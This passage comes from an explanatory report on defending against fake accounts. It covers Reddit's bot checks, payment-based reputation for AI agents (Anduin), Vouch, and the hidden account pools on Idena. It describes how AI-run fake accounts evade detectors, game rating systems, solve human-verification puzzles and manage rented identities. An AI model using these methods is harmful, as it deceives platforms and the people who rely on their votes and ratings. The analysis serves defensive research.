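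Operators can also make fakes behave more normally. If posting speed is a signal, an operator can slow the accounts down. The Zurich accounts already did this, with random delays and about one comment a day each. The table shows what happens to the example platform as its fakes become harder to distinguish.

| Situation | Fakes flagged | Real users challenged | Real users per fake |
|---|---|---|---|
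| Detector flags 60% of fakes and 1% of real users | 6,000 | 9,900 | 1.7 |
| Fakes behave more normally, and it flags only 20% | 2,000 | 9,900 | 5 |
| Platform lowers its threshold to flag 60% again, and 5% of real users | 6,000 | 49,500 | 8.3 |
| Fakes behave exactly like real users, and it flags 1% of both | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |

In the last row, the detector is no better than choosing accounts at random. Even if the platform flagged more accounts, it would still challenge 99 real users for each fake account.

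A flagged fake may also pass the challenge. If half of them do, the platform in the first row challenges 3.3 real users for each fake it stops, compared with 1.7 for each fake it flags. Some real users will fail or refuse the challenge. If 5% do, the platform loses 495 of them in the first row and 2,475 in the third. That is still far better than banning everyone the detector flags. The main advantage of a challenge is that it usually delays wrongly suspected users by a few seconds instead of removing their accounts.

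Reddit says it has cut false positives in its enforcement by more than 40%. A 40% cut would reduce the number of real users wrongly flagged in the first row from 9,900 to 5,940, or about one for each fake. But Social Media Today's report doesn't include the starting rate. If it was 5%, a 40% cut would leave it at 3%, three times the rate the example started with.

The same detector would do worse for a site like Digg because it would leave a larger share of fake accounts. If half the accounts on a new site are fake, the detector flags 60 fakes for every real user, so false alarms are not the main problem. But it misses 40% of the fakes. If the site removes every fake it flags, 29% of the remaining accounts will be fake, compared with 0.4% on the site where 1% were fake to begin with. Digg could therefore have banned tens of thousands of accounts, nearly all of them correctly, and still have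 been unable to trust its votes.

### The case for rare checks, and the case against

Huffman justifies testing so few people by arguing that Reddit depends on anonymity. He told users that Reddit wanted "to confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". In his June post, he argued that pseudonyms make people safer, more honest and more willing to take part, according to PPC Land. Reddit prefers outside services that don't tell it who a user is and don't learn the user's Reddit name or activity. Even so, several users said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks compulsory.

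People who expect a detector to misjudge them have the most reason to worry about these checks. One user told Reddit that Instagram had wrongly flagged her as a bot, and that sending videos of herself had not restored her account. Others worried about hostile reports. Reddit uses user reports and comments accusing someone of being a bot as signals, so a group of users or a persona network could try to have people with unpopular views challenged repeatedly.

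Critics such as Novaknown argue that Reddit checks only the accounts it suspects, so a careful operator may never face a check. Novaknown adds that the Zurich accounts would have passed anyway, since each had a researcher behind it and Reddit allows AI-written posts. This is probably right, because a researcher who read every comment could also have unlocked a phone to pass the check. But Novaknown goes too far in claiming that nobody caught the accounts. Reddit had shadow-banned most of them within two weeks, so ordinary detection did more in this case than a human check would have.

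Novaknown also points to Reddit's financial incentive to tolerate fake activity, which can add to the audience it sells to advertisers. Advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the previous quarter. But Reddit also has an incentive to limit fake activity, because advertisers and AI companies pay it for the opinions of real people. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how visible the fakes are.

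Since 2025, Reddit users have been able to hide their posting history, which protects them from harassment but also makes fake accounts harder for outsiders to spot. Reddit's own systems can still read hidden histories, but volunteers can't. Moderators complained that bot farms were using the option to conceal coordinated behaviour, and one proposed restricting it to accounts at least a year old to raise the cost of bot farming.

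Testing everyone would catch the fakes that otherwise go untested, but on the platform with a million accounts, 990,000 real users would have to take the test along with the 10,000 fakes. An operator with a phone and a patient worker could still pass it 60 times. To prevent that, someone has to recognise people who have already enrolled. An outside service could do this for Reddit by supplying a code that stays the same each time the same person verifies, without revealing a name. PPC Land reports that Huffman favours services of this type, such as World ID.

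## Reputation among AI agents: ratings from payment histories

Some AI agents now buy data, software services and computing power from other programs. Verifying that a human stands behind the seller wouldn't tell the buyer whether the service is good. The buyer also can't rely on counting reviews, as a human shopper might, because an operator can open a hundred accounts and have them praise one another. The vote in the first section fails for the same reason.

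Sybil accounts already rate agents registered through ERC-8004, a protocol that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and lets others rate it there. Xiong and Li (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its use on three blockchains up to May 2026. After they removed all the feedback they had flagged as coming from Sybil accounts, 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base. Many registered agents were also little more than placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

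Even honest ratings can be weaker evidence when they aren't independent. Johnson points out that agents built on the same language model make correlated judgments, so a hundred honest agents may all fall for the same fraud.

### Cheng and Friedman's theorem

Changing the formula behind a simple public score can't make it sybilproof. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves the theorem mentioned in the first section, that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof. A reputation function takes a graph of who has rated whom and gives each account a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping two accounts' names also swaps their scores. Review counts and average ratings are symmetric, and so is PageRank, the formula that ranks web pages by their links.

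"Sybilproof" has two common meanings. A function is value-sybilproof if an operator can't use fake accounts to get a higher score than its original account had. It is rank-sybilproof if an operator can't use fake accounts to catch up with an account that was ahead. The theorem concerns rank, and it excludes functions that give everyone the same score.

The proof works by copying the graph. Suppose a market has 11 accounts, and the operator's account ranks last. The operator creates 11 fakes, one for each existing account, and has them rate one another exactly as the originals do. The graph now has two identical halves with no links between them. A symmetric function ignores account names, so it must give each fake the same score as the account it copies. The copy of the top account therefore ties for first place, although no honest user has rated a fake.

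The operator doesn't always need to copy the whole market. According to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem still holds if the operator can add only one extra identity.

### Trust from one participant's point of view

The solution is to give up symmetry and measure trust from one participant's viewpoint. If Alice computes the scores herself, starting from people she already trusts, a copied market doesn't help the operator, because nobody on Alice's side has a link to it and every account in it scores zero.

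The links form a trust graph. An operator needs attack edges, which are links from honest participants to fakes, to gain anything from it. One way to limit this gain is to treat each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust it carries. An account's score is the maximum flow, the most that Alice could send to it through all the pipes at once.

Suppose Alice trusts Ben with a weight of 5 and Chloe with a weight of 4. Ben and Chloe each trust Dev, an honest seller, with a weight of 3, so Dev scores 6. An operator runs a thousand fakes that all trust one another with a weight of a million. The operator has won over Ben, who trusts one fake with a weight of 2, and Chloe, who trusts another with a weight of 1. Any trust that flows from Alice to the fakes must pass through those two attack edges, so no fake can score more than 3, even if the operator adds another thousand. A simple count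 of endorsements would have given each fake 999 from the other fakes.

This limit applies to the fakes' combined score only if Alice sends flow to all of them at the same time, so that they share the 3 units. If she scores them one by one, each can score 3, and their scores can add up to 3,000. A service that offered one free task to every account with a score of 3 would give the operator a thousand free tasks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) make this objection to maximum flow in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* and argue that a defence should limit the fakes' total reputation relative to what the operator has actually contributed.

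Maximum flow doesn't protect rankings either, according to Loiseau, although Stannat and colleagues describe it as rank-sybilproof. A small example supports Loiseau. Alice trusts the operator's account with a weight of 2 and a rival with a weight of 1, and the operator's account trusts the rival with a weight of 2. The rival scores 3 and the operator scores 2. If the operator moves its endorsement from the rival to a new fake account that nobody else trusts, the rival's score drops to 1 and the operator ranks ahead with its own score still at 2.

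Personal scores also have a social drawback. Prost cites earlier work that describes the choice between global and personal trust as a balance between the tyranny of the majority and echo chambers. If Alice hears only from people her friends trust, she may never find a good seller outside that circle.

### How Anduin turns payments into trust

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that pay for services. The researchers work at the research arm of Circle, which issues USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. Their data come from x402, a protocol for small automatic payments. A server answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment, and an intermediary called a facilitator records it on a blockchain.

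The dataset covers 157 days from March to August 2026. It contains 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent, too small for some other safeguards. For example, one scheme pays an outside evaluator to check each job, but its minimum can be $1, a hundred times the median payment.

Anduin links each buyer to the providers it has paid and weights each link based on the amount. To rate a new provider for a particular buyer, it looks for three-link routes in which the buyer has paid one provider, another customer has also paid that provider, and that customer has paid the new provider. If there is no such route, the new provider gets no rating.

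Ramji and colleagues propose three rules for scoring the routes. Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4. Another customer has paid $8 each to that provider and the candidate, and a third has paid $1 to each.

- The flow rule uses ordinary maximum flow. The buyer's own $4 is the bottleneck, so the candidate scores 4.
- The sum rule gives each fellow customer a separate copy of the buyer's $4. The first customer adds 4 and the second adds 1, for a score of 5.
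- The amplified rule pools the copies. The buyer's link now has a capacity of $8, and one customer can use all of it, so the candidate scores 8.

All three protect against fakes in the same way. A fake counts as a fellow customer only after it has paid one of the buyer's known providers, and the operator doesn't get that money back. Payments from the fake to the operator's own provider cost only a fee, but they can't give that provider more trust than the fake gained by paying known providers. Ramji and colleagues prove that an operator who spends m dollars at honest providers can't raise its score above m. An operator who spends $6 would score at most 6, whether it used one fake or a thousand fakes paying 0.6 cents each.

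The proof assumes that the operator controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has paid the operator's provider.

### What the simulated attacks cost

Ramji and colleagues tested the rules on 813 buyers who paid a provider for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June. They scored each buyer's candidate providers using the previous 90 days of payments and checked whether the provider the buyer chose came first. The lists averaged 381 candidates, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. For the attack, they inserted a provider with no honest customers, allowed it unlimited fake buyers, and calculated the least it would have to spend to reach a given place on all 813 lists.

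| Rule | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 5 | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Amount spent by fellow customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

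The standard method in recommendation systems counts fellow customers, and it predicts choices about as well as the amplified rule. But an operator can manipulate it for $358. Manipulating the amplified rule costs $8,259, which is 23 times as much and equals 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent. The flow rule is safe but not very useful, because it gives several candidates the same score for 78% of buyers.

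The 20% figure applies only to first place. An agent that compares the top five offers is exposed at 4% of spending, and one that compares the top 25 is exposed at 1.3%. For a place in the top five or top 25, the flow rule costs more to attack than the amplified rule.

Buyers also differ widely from the average. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an operator could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that. A provider that delivered nothing would recover this by capturing 2.3% of the buyer's spending over the next 90 days. Attacking the 79 biggest buyers costs $5,490, or 14.6% of their spending. Adding the other 734 costs a further $2,769, or 74% of theirs. An operator would therefore probably attack only the large buyers.

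### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated operator gets only a ranking for its payments, but a real one would also receive the services its fakes bought. If it already uses popular providers, it could make those purchases through its fakes and gain some of its reputation at no extra cost. It could also serve honest customers well for a month and then cheat them. Their earlier payments would still support its rating, a situation the proof excludes.

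The treatment of fees may be a larger problem. In the attack tests, Ramji and colleagues assume that the operator pays a 1.7-cent fee on each payment, and they count this fee towards the weight of the link. But *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that x402 facilitators pay the blockchain fee for the customer. If a known provider charges a tenth of a cent per request, a fake would get 1.8 cents of credit for spending 0.1 cents. At that rate, the $8,259 attack would cost about $460. Weighting links by dollars alone would avoid this and lower Anduin's accuracy only from 22.8% to 22.5%.

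The payment records may also contain a lot of activity that isn't trade. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days ending in June 2026. They classed 21.2% as fictitious because the money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed group. Another 63.8% were within clusters of linked wallets, which could belong to a single operator or to a company that manages wallets for many customers. The other 15% went to someone outside the payer's known cluster.

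Ramji and colleagues remove payments from a wallet to itself but don't describe filtering out linked wallets. Their data cover more blockchains and only partly overlap in time, so the same percentages may not apply. Still, some of the purchases Anduin predicts correctly could be payments from an operator's scripts to the operator's own services. The test also measures whether buyers chose a provider, not whether they were satisfied with it.

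None of these buyers had used Anduin's ratings either. If agents began to follow the ratings, each recommendation would lead to payments that strengthened the next one, and an operator who bought first place for a month might keep it without spending more.

### How newcomers fare

A buyer that has never paid anyone has no known providers, so Anduin can't rate anything for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting from a curated list of providers, which brings back the trusted authority the system was meant to avoid. After the buyer's first payment, Anduin can produce some ratings.

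But most x402 buyers don't stay long enough to benefit. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. The test included only buyers who came back and paid someone new, and these 813 were 0.6% of the total.

New providers have a harder time because Anduin can't rate them until a fellow customer has paid them, and the test left out providers with fewer than two buyers. An honest newcomer could pay for a place in the rankings just as an attacker would, but few could afford it. Ling and colleagues found that median lifetime revenue was $3.96 among the listed providers on Base that had ever received a payment. Newcomers' wait for customers is similar to the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, in which customers cheat newcomers.

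An alternative version of Anduin weights each link by the number of different days on which a buyer paid a provider. It predicts choices better than any other version, ranking the right provider first 25.5% of the time. Faking a ten-day relationship takes at least ten days, but an operator can age thousands of fakes at once, as with karma and account-age rules. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their attack tests because they couldn't put a price on waiting.

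### A good record in the wrong skill

Anduin measures whether similar customers pay a provider, but not what they pay it for. An agent with an excellent record in one task may be useless at another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies systems that keep a separate score for each skill. Most agents have few results in any one skill, so these systems also use results from related skills but give them less weight.

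The discount can fail completely. Suppose a system counts results in a related skill at a tenth of their normal weight. An honest agent has handled 100 payment tasks with a 90% success rate. An attacker has completed one easy task in the related skill and has never handled a payment. Its estimated payment score is a weighted average:

(0.1 × 1 × 100%) / (0.1 × 1) = 100%

The discount cancels out because there is no other evidence to average with, so the system sends its payment tasks to the attacker. This would happen even if the weight were lowered to a hundredth. In one of Xia and Wang's tests, this attack raised the average loss of competence from 0 to 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible.

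Proof that the record is real doesn't help, because the attacker did complete the easy task. Xia and Wang's best defence is to ignore an agent's results in other skills when it has none in the skill being rated. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker can still get around it by completing some real tasks in that skill.

### Are attack edges still scarce?

Anduin's attack edges are payments, so each has a price in dollars. In a social network, an attack edge is a friendship or an endorsement, which an operator can get by being likeable. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilRank (2012), two influential defences based on trust graphs, both assume that operators can get very few of these links. Prost explains that both defences take short random walks from trusted accounts, moving at each step to a randomly chosen contact. Because few links lead to the fakes, most walks end among honest accounts.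 SybilRank treats an account as suspicious if walks seldom end there.

Suppose 10,000 honest accounts have 20 honest contacts each, and 100 attack edges link them to fake accounts. A random walk starting from an honest account has about a 0.05% chance of crossing an attack edge at each step, or 0.5% over ten steps. If persuasive agents earned an average of one link per honest account, there would be 10,000 attack edges. A ten-step walk would then have a 39% chance of reaching the fake accounts, and the method could no longer reliably separate the two groups.

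The graph-database company Ultipa says in its SybilRank documentation that attack edges should be rare because the method targets fakes that operators create and maintain cheaply, and such fakes can't befriend many real users. This argument was reasonable when cheap accounts were also unconvincing, but it is much weaker now that a model can write 300 comments for 38 cents.

The Zurich experiment gives some idea of how readily people respond to such accounts. If r/changemyview had treated deltas as trust links, the AI comments would have gained attack edges at more than twice the rate that human comments gained honest edges. However, people may be slower to befriend or recommend an account than to award it a delta.

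Patient operators can earn much stronger trust. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. An account named Jia Tan had planted it after making useful contributions for more than two years and becoming a co-maintainer of the project. The operation needed only one well-placed attack edge. Earning that kind of trust used to take years of skilled work, and coding agents can now do much of that work.

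Operators can also choose whom to approach. Prost reports a finding by Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu that attacks on the periphery of a network defeat methods of this type. Honest accounts there have few contacts, so a random walk rarely reaches them, just as it rarely reaches fakes, and the two look much alike.

One response is to require several kinds of evidence. Prost proposes ranking each account by its weakest signal, so that an operator who inflates one signal gains nothing unless the others rise too. In simulations, networks of fake accounts lost rank once they manipulated more than a little, but the rankings of honest accounts also matched their quality less closely.

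### Vouch and the return of personal introductions

Open-source projects have long accepted code from strangers. Writing a plausible change took effort and some understanding of the project, which kept out most people who had nothing useful to contribute. AI removed that barrier, and maintainers began to receive large numbers of worthless contributions.

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, known for the company HashiCorp and the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in response. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes Hashimoto as saying that people can't contribute unless someone has vouched for them, and that a project can "denounce" very bad users to block them. Those with the right to vouch do so from the command line or in a comment on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code. The software can automatically close code submissions from people who haven't been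 vouched for.

Vouch's list is a plain text file with one username per line and a minus sign marking each denounced user, according to its own page. Each project that uses Vouch decides who can vouch, what standard they apply and what happens to people without a vouch, according to Vouch's description on Ecosyste.ms. Ghostty uses the tool.

Vouch applies Cheng and Friedman's lesson in a simple form. It counts only endorsements from people the project already trusts, so fake accounts gain nothing by praising one another, however many there are. Vouch doesn't limit anyone to one account, since a vouch belongs to a username and not to a person. It also doesn't prevent a vouched contributor from handing the account to an agent. The project can withdraw the vouch afterwards, but by then someone has already had to read the bad code.

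The system is hardest on people without connections. Before, a student who found a bug in an unfamiliar project could just send a fix. Under a strict policy, the student first has to get a maintainer's attention, which is easier for someone who writes English well or has met the maintainers at a conference. Maintainers also have to judge the introductions, and an agent can write those as easily as it writes code. If each introduction takes two minutes to read, 300 take ten hours, which volunteers might prefer to spend on the software.

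Projects can reduce the burden by accepting one another's lists, an option that It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes. A single introduction can then get a newcomer into many projects, but it can do the same for an operator. Suppose each person with the right to vouch has a 1% chance of being fooled by a particular operator during a year. If a project relies on 30 such people, the operator has a 26% chance of getting in. If it accepts other projects' lists and so relies on 300, the chance is 95%. A mistaken or malicious denunciation could also spread and shut someone out of dozens of projects.

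In the Hacker News forum post *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer describes a program that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and computes one score for each user. Vouches from projects with more stars, GitHub's version of a like, count for more. The next step would be to let projects use the score to approve contributors automatically. This would bring back a global score of the kind that Cheng and Friedman showed to be vulnerable. An operator could create its own projects, have fake accounts give them stars, and use those projects to vouch for the rest of its accounts.

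## Idena: unique humans under hidden control

Neither payment histories nor vouches stop one person from owning several accounts. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to prevent this. Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, came close to admitting each person only once, without collecting names, documents or biometric data. Its public records show that within three years a few operators controlled a large share of the accounts, although nearly every account had a different person behind it.

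### How Idena admits people

At a fixed time every one to three weeks, Idena gives all participants two minutes to solve six puzzles called flips. Each flip shows four pictures in two different orders, only one of which tells a story, such as mixing flour into dough and frying it to make pancakes. One person can't easily take the test for two accounts in that time, and everyone has to return for later sessions to keep their identity. Holding each session simultaneously for everyone meets one of Douceur's conditions, that all testing happens at the same moment. The puzzles also test human attention, which people have in much more equal amounts than computing power.

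Participants make the flips themselves by finding four pictures that tell a story using two random keywords from Idena. In a second, longer session of 30 minutes, larger groups judge each flip, and the network accepts an answer if about two thirds of the group agree. According to Idena's *FAQ*, participants must score at least 60% in the short session, an average of 75% over their last ten short sessions, and 75% in the long session. A newcomer also needs an invitation from an existing member, who has only one or two to give. People whose disabilities prevent them from solving picture puzzles can't join.

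In the original design, each established account had one vote on changes to the network's rules. Accounts also earned broadly equal rewards in Idena's own coin for passing the sessions and for running a node, a computer that helps check transactions. A fifth of these rewards stayed locked until the owner closed the account. This discouraged sales, because a seller could keep a copy of the account's private key, close the account after the sale and take the locked coins. Outright sales have been a problem for other schemes, including World ID's iris-based credentials.

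Idena's designers also considered attackers who hire people to take the test. They argued that such an attacker would have to coordinate many workers within the same two minutes, and that the workers might prefer to validate their own identities. But coordination proved manageable, and workers can only prefer to validate their own identities if they know they could have one.

### How the hidden pools came to light

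In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied Idena from its launch to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its coins, though their findings are unflattering to the project.

The first clue came from payment records, which showed groups of accounts sending their rewards to a single address at the same moment. The coins then went to an exchange and never came back. This suggested that one operator had the private keys to all of these accounts. Modified versions of Idena's software also appeared that let people solve flips without seeing the key to their account. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the tests for local currency or found others to take them.

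Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers. Their arrangement is an extreme form of credential renting, because some recruits never knew that a key existed and others had seen it but didn't understand what it controlled.

The researchers could measure the problem better after March 2021, when Idena began to let accounts join pools openly. They examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every pool, accounts had acted simultaneously or in sequence, and money had flowed to the operator, with minor exceptions. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same operator, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities. The table shows their position in May 2022. The second row includes the figures in the last two rows.

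| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 entities | at least 40% | 48% |
| The three largest entities | 19% | 24% |

Three entities controlled about 3,000 Idena accounts, based on the network's peak of 15,778 the month before. The real concentration was probably higher, because the researchers didn't check 84 medium-sized pools that held another 21.5% of the accounts.

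There is strong evidence that operators held other people's keys, but weaker evidence that participants didn't understand the arrangement, since some people might hand over a key for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that nobody advertised a key-holding service and that they saw no complaints or lawsuits from participants, but the lack of complaints could also mean that people were content. The Russian operator and an Indonesian one, who together controlled about 14% of accounts, confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. An Egyptian operator posted images of children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them. For Sybil resistance, the participants' understanding matters less than the fact that one operator could direct hundreds of accounts.

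### The rent a person will accept

A uniqueness check limits how many credentials exist, but it doesn't determine who directs them. An attacker who can't invent another human can rent one. Let v be what a credential is worth to the operator between one session and the next, w the payment its owner accepts, and k the operator's other costs for that credential. Renting is profitable if:

v > w + k

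From January 2020 to May 2022, an Idena account earned between $1.60 and $98 per session, with a median of $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues used daily incomes to estimate a median hourly wage of 72 cents in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. Average earnings give higher hourly figures of $1.10 and $4.21. If a session takes half an hour including preparation, the participant's time costs between 36 cents and $2.11 at these rates. The amount the operators paid is unknown.

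Suppose an operator pays each participant $1 and spends $7 on a rented server for each account over three weeks. At the median reward, the operator keeps $6 per account, or $3,000 from 500 accounts. The $6 includes the locked fifth of the reward, which the operator can collect by closing the account.

The payment a person accepts depends on what they know. Someone who understands Idena could earn the $14 alone by running a node, updating software and selling the coins. They would let an operator take over only if paid nearly that much, so the operator could profit only by doing these chores more cheaply. Some of the smaller pools probably provided an honest service of this kind. Someone who has never heard of the $14 will compare the operator's offer with local wages instead, and the puppeteer profits from the difference between the $14 and the payment that person accepts.

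Better information would help less on a service that pays its users nothing, such as a forum. Even a well-informed person might lend a forum login for what half an hour of their time is worth. If a forum required a session like Idena's every two weeks, paying 60 people $1 a session would cost $120 a month, and GPT-6 Luna could write for all 60 accounts for another $23. The total of $143 is not much more than the $119 that 60 phone-verified fakes cost in the first section, but it excludes the cost of finding and managing 60 people, which could well exceed the $120 paid to them.

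### Why the first countermeasures failed

In December 2020 Idena began watermarking the puzzle pages, partly to alert participants who had reached them through an operator's software. Few responded. A notice doesn't help people who can't read it or have no reason to care, and an operator can replace anyone who leaves. Idena dropped the watermarks in August 2022.

Expelling the known pools would have encouraged operators to hide better, so in March 2021 Idena introduced delegation instead. An account could now join a pool, which ran one node for all its members, collected most of their rewards and had a single vote. The operator did not need the members' private keys. Delegation was supposed to make pools visible and remove the honest reasons for sharing keys.

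It also made pools much cheaper to run. Ohlhaver and colleagues express the change in two formulas for a pool of a accounts, where c is the session reward, m the reward for running a node, t the cost of a participant's time and n the cost of a node:

profit before delegation = a × (c + m − t − n)

profit after delegation = a × (c + m − t) − n

If time costs $1 and a node costs $7, as assumed earlier, a pool of 500 accounts would make or lose the following amounts per session.

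| Total reward per account | Before delegation | After delegation |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | $3,000 profit | $6,493 profit |
| $2 | $3,000 loss | $493 profit |

At a $2 reward, a pool now broke even with only seven accounts. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. Because the network issued a fixed number of coins, each new pooled account reduced everyone else's reward. The operators also sold their coins quickly, which pushed down the price. By May 2022, members feared that the network would collapse.

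Delegation did at least limit the large pools' voting power. Each pool had only one vote, so the large pools controlled 2.4% of the votes, while accounts outside pools had 89%. Independent members could therefore still change the rules.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

The members chose to pay people partly for the coins they locked in their accounts, known as their stake. The developer midenaio had proposed this in March 2022. According to *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022), an account's share of certain rewards depends on its stake raised to the power of 0.9, while its voting power stays the same. A stake of 100 coins counts as 63 and a stake of 1,000 counts as 501, so ten times the stake earns about eight times the reward. An account with no stake gets none of these rewards, so an operator with 500 recruits would have to lock coins in all 500 accounts to collect them from each one.

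However, diminishing returns also reward people for having more accounts. If an operator divides 1,000 coins equally among ten accounts, they count as 631 instead of 501, or 26% more. Dividing the same sum among 500 accounts gives 86% more. midenaio acknowledges that pools would gain in this way, and rejected a power of 0.5 because it would have let large pools dominate. At that setting, an operator with 500 accounts could multiply the reward by 22. Any power below 1 leaves some incentive to collect identities. A power of 1 would remove the advantage of splitting, but it would make rewards proportional to wealth.

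In July 2022, *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022) proposed extending the rule to the rewards for running nodes, because by then about 8,000 accounts depended on only about 40 nodes. In a simulation of one period between sessions, the change cut the amount going to pools of more than 50 accounts from about 241,000 coins to 164,000, and raised the amount going to people running their own nodes from 28,000 to 110,000. Newcomers with small stakes would receive fewer coins, making rewards even less equal.

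The changes seem to have driven out some of the biggest operators. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that one of the three largest networks broke up after the July proposal took effect, and that the Indonesian pool, which had grown to more than 1,400 accounts, closed after two later changes to rewards. Other people adapted. In *IIP-12* (2023), midenaio described participants who accepted invitations from members with large stakes, collected the newcomer's bonus, closed their identities to cash out, and looked for another invitation.

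Changing Idena's rewards can deter operators who want coins. It does much less to deter those who rent credentials to influence a vote or discussion elsewhere, because their gain doesn't depend on Idena's payments.

### What an agent adds

The owner of a rented identity only has to appear at the sessions, and an agent can do everything in between. At the first section's rates, with two sessions a month at $1 each, a forum account costs $68 a month if a worker writes its posts and $2.38 if Luna does. The owner's appearances account for 84% of the lower cost.

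Agents could reduce the operator's management costs too. A model can message several hundred participants in their own languages to remind them about the next session, answer their questions and check that they attended. How much this would save is uncertain, because an operator still has to find people and get money to them.

A rented credential can also mislead an investigator. If an agent harasses someone, its credential might lead only to a person who solved picture puzzles for a dollar and never learned the operator's name. Automated posts alone don't prove that a credential is rented, because its rightful owner might also use an agent to write them.

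### Can models now pass the test?

Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots had failed to create accounts during the period they studied. To test how well models could solve flips, Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025), in *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, collected 11,674 of the network's early puzzles. The best single model got 77.9% right, a combination of 15 models got 85.2%, and humans got 95.3%. Models did better when given written captions than when given the pictures themselves.

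Idena doesn't require human-level accuracy, though. If answers are independent, the single model would reach the pass marks for both parts of a session about 60% of the time, and the combination about 90%. The combination would also usually meet the ten-session average. These models date from 2024 and much stronger ones are now available, so Idena's puzzles are probably no longer a serious obstacle. However, Plesner and colleagues excluded flips without a consensus answer, and the flips they used were from before Idena added visual noise to the pictures.

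The pools may have made Idena's flip puzzles easier for AI models to solve. In November 2022, midenaio warned in *IIP-7* that large pools were making flips centrally from templates, such as a person waking up, and that AI could learn to solve them. midenaio proposed higher rewards for extra flips from members with a stake.

If models can pass the test, holding every session at the same time no longer limits each person to one identity, because an operator can run a thousand copies of a model at once. Invitations then become the main barrier. After each session, Idena aims to issue about half as many invitations as it has members, and an operator whose fake accounts become established can use their invitations to admit more.

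The network's size in 2026 is unclear. It had reached its 153rd period by early 2025, and Idena reported 8,136 validated identities, about half the 2022 peak, in an undated results post.

### Three remedies and their limits

Coercion-resistant registration would make rented credentials unreliable. In one design, a person registers in a private booth and leaves with one real credential and several fakes that look the same. The system silently ignores votes cast with the fakes, so a buyer can't tell whether a purchased credential works. This suits a secret ballot but works badly where credentials have visible effects, because a buyer can test whether a post appears or a reward arrives. It also relies on participants understanding which credential to keep, and many of Idena's participants seem not to have understood the credentials they had.

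Under a related proposal, account holders would prove that they have unrestricted use of their private key and so can't have made a binding promise about how to vote. Ohlhaver and colleagues object that such a proof shows only that somebody has the key. A puppeteer who created the account could also provide it.

Another remedy is the "pseudonym party", an in-person gathering held at the same time in many places. Organisers close the doors, and each person receives one anonymous token on the way out. A model can't attend, and nobody can attend two gatherings at once. But an operator can bring people by bus and collect their tokens afterwards. If attendance takes three hours, the operator pays $2.16 for the time of someone who earns 72 cents an hour, while an honest participant who earns $30 an hour gives up $90 worth of time. The gatherings also exclude people who can't travel, and dishonest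 local organisers could hand out extra tokens.

The remaining option is to give less weight to accounts that act together, accepting that operators will control many credentials. Idena's rule of one vote per pool is a simple version, and it probably saved the network in 2022. Operators could try to evade it by splitting a pool into many pools of one account each. Zen (2022) therefore proposed in *IIP-8* that a pool's vote count only if at least one member still had full voting rights, which an account loses for a time after leaving a pool. But an operator can avoid the rule by never openly pooling the accounts. At $1 per participant and $7 per separate node, 60 apparently independent votes would cost $480 per session, and the accounts' rewards might cover all of it.

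Ohlhaver and colleagues would go further and favour proposals that win support from groups who usually disagree. A basic discount could count a group of n connected people as √n votes. In the first section's example, the operator's 60 accounts would count as 7.7 votes, and the proposal would fail by 79 to 28.7. But if the 79 opponents all belonged to one residents' association, they would count as only 8.9 votes, and the proposal would pass. The discount also requires knowing who associates with whom, which many people have good reason to keep private. And an operator can give each agent different interests, contacts and opinions, and have them agree only on the vote that matters.

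## World ID: one iris, one credential

Idena made people return every few weeks to prove that each account still had its own human. Another approach is to check a person thoroughly once and give them a credential that works on many services. World ID, which identifies people by their irises, is the best-known attempt to do this globally.

### What a personhood credential has to do

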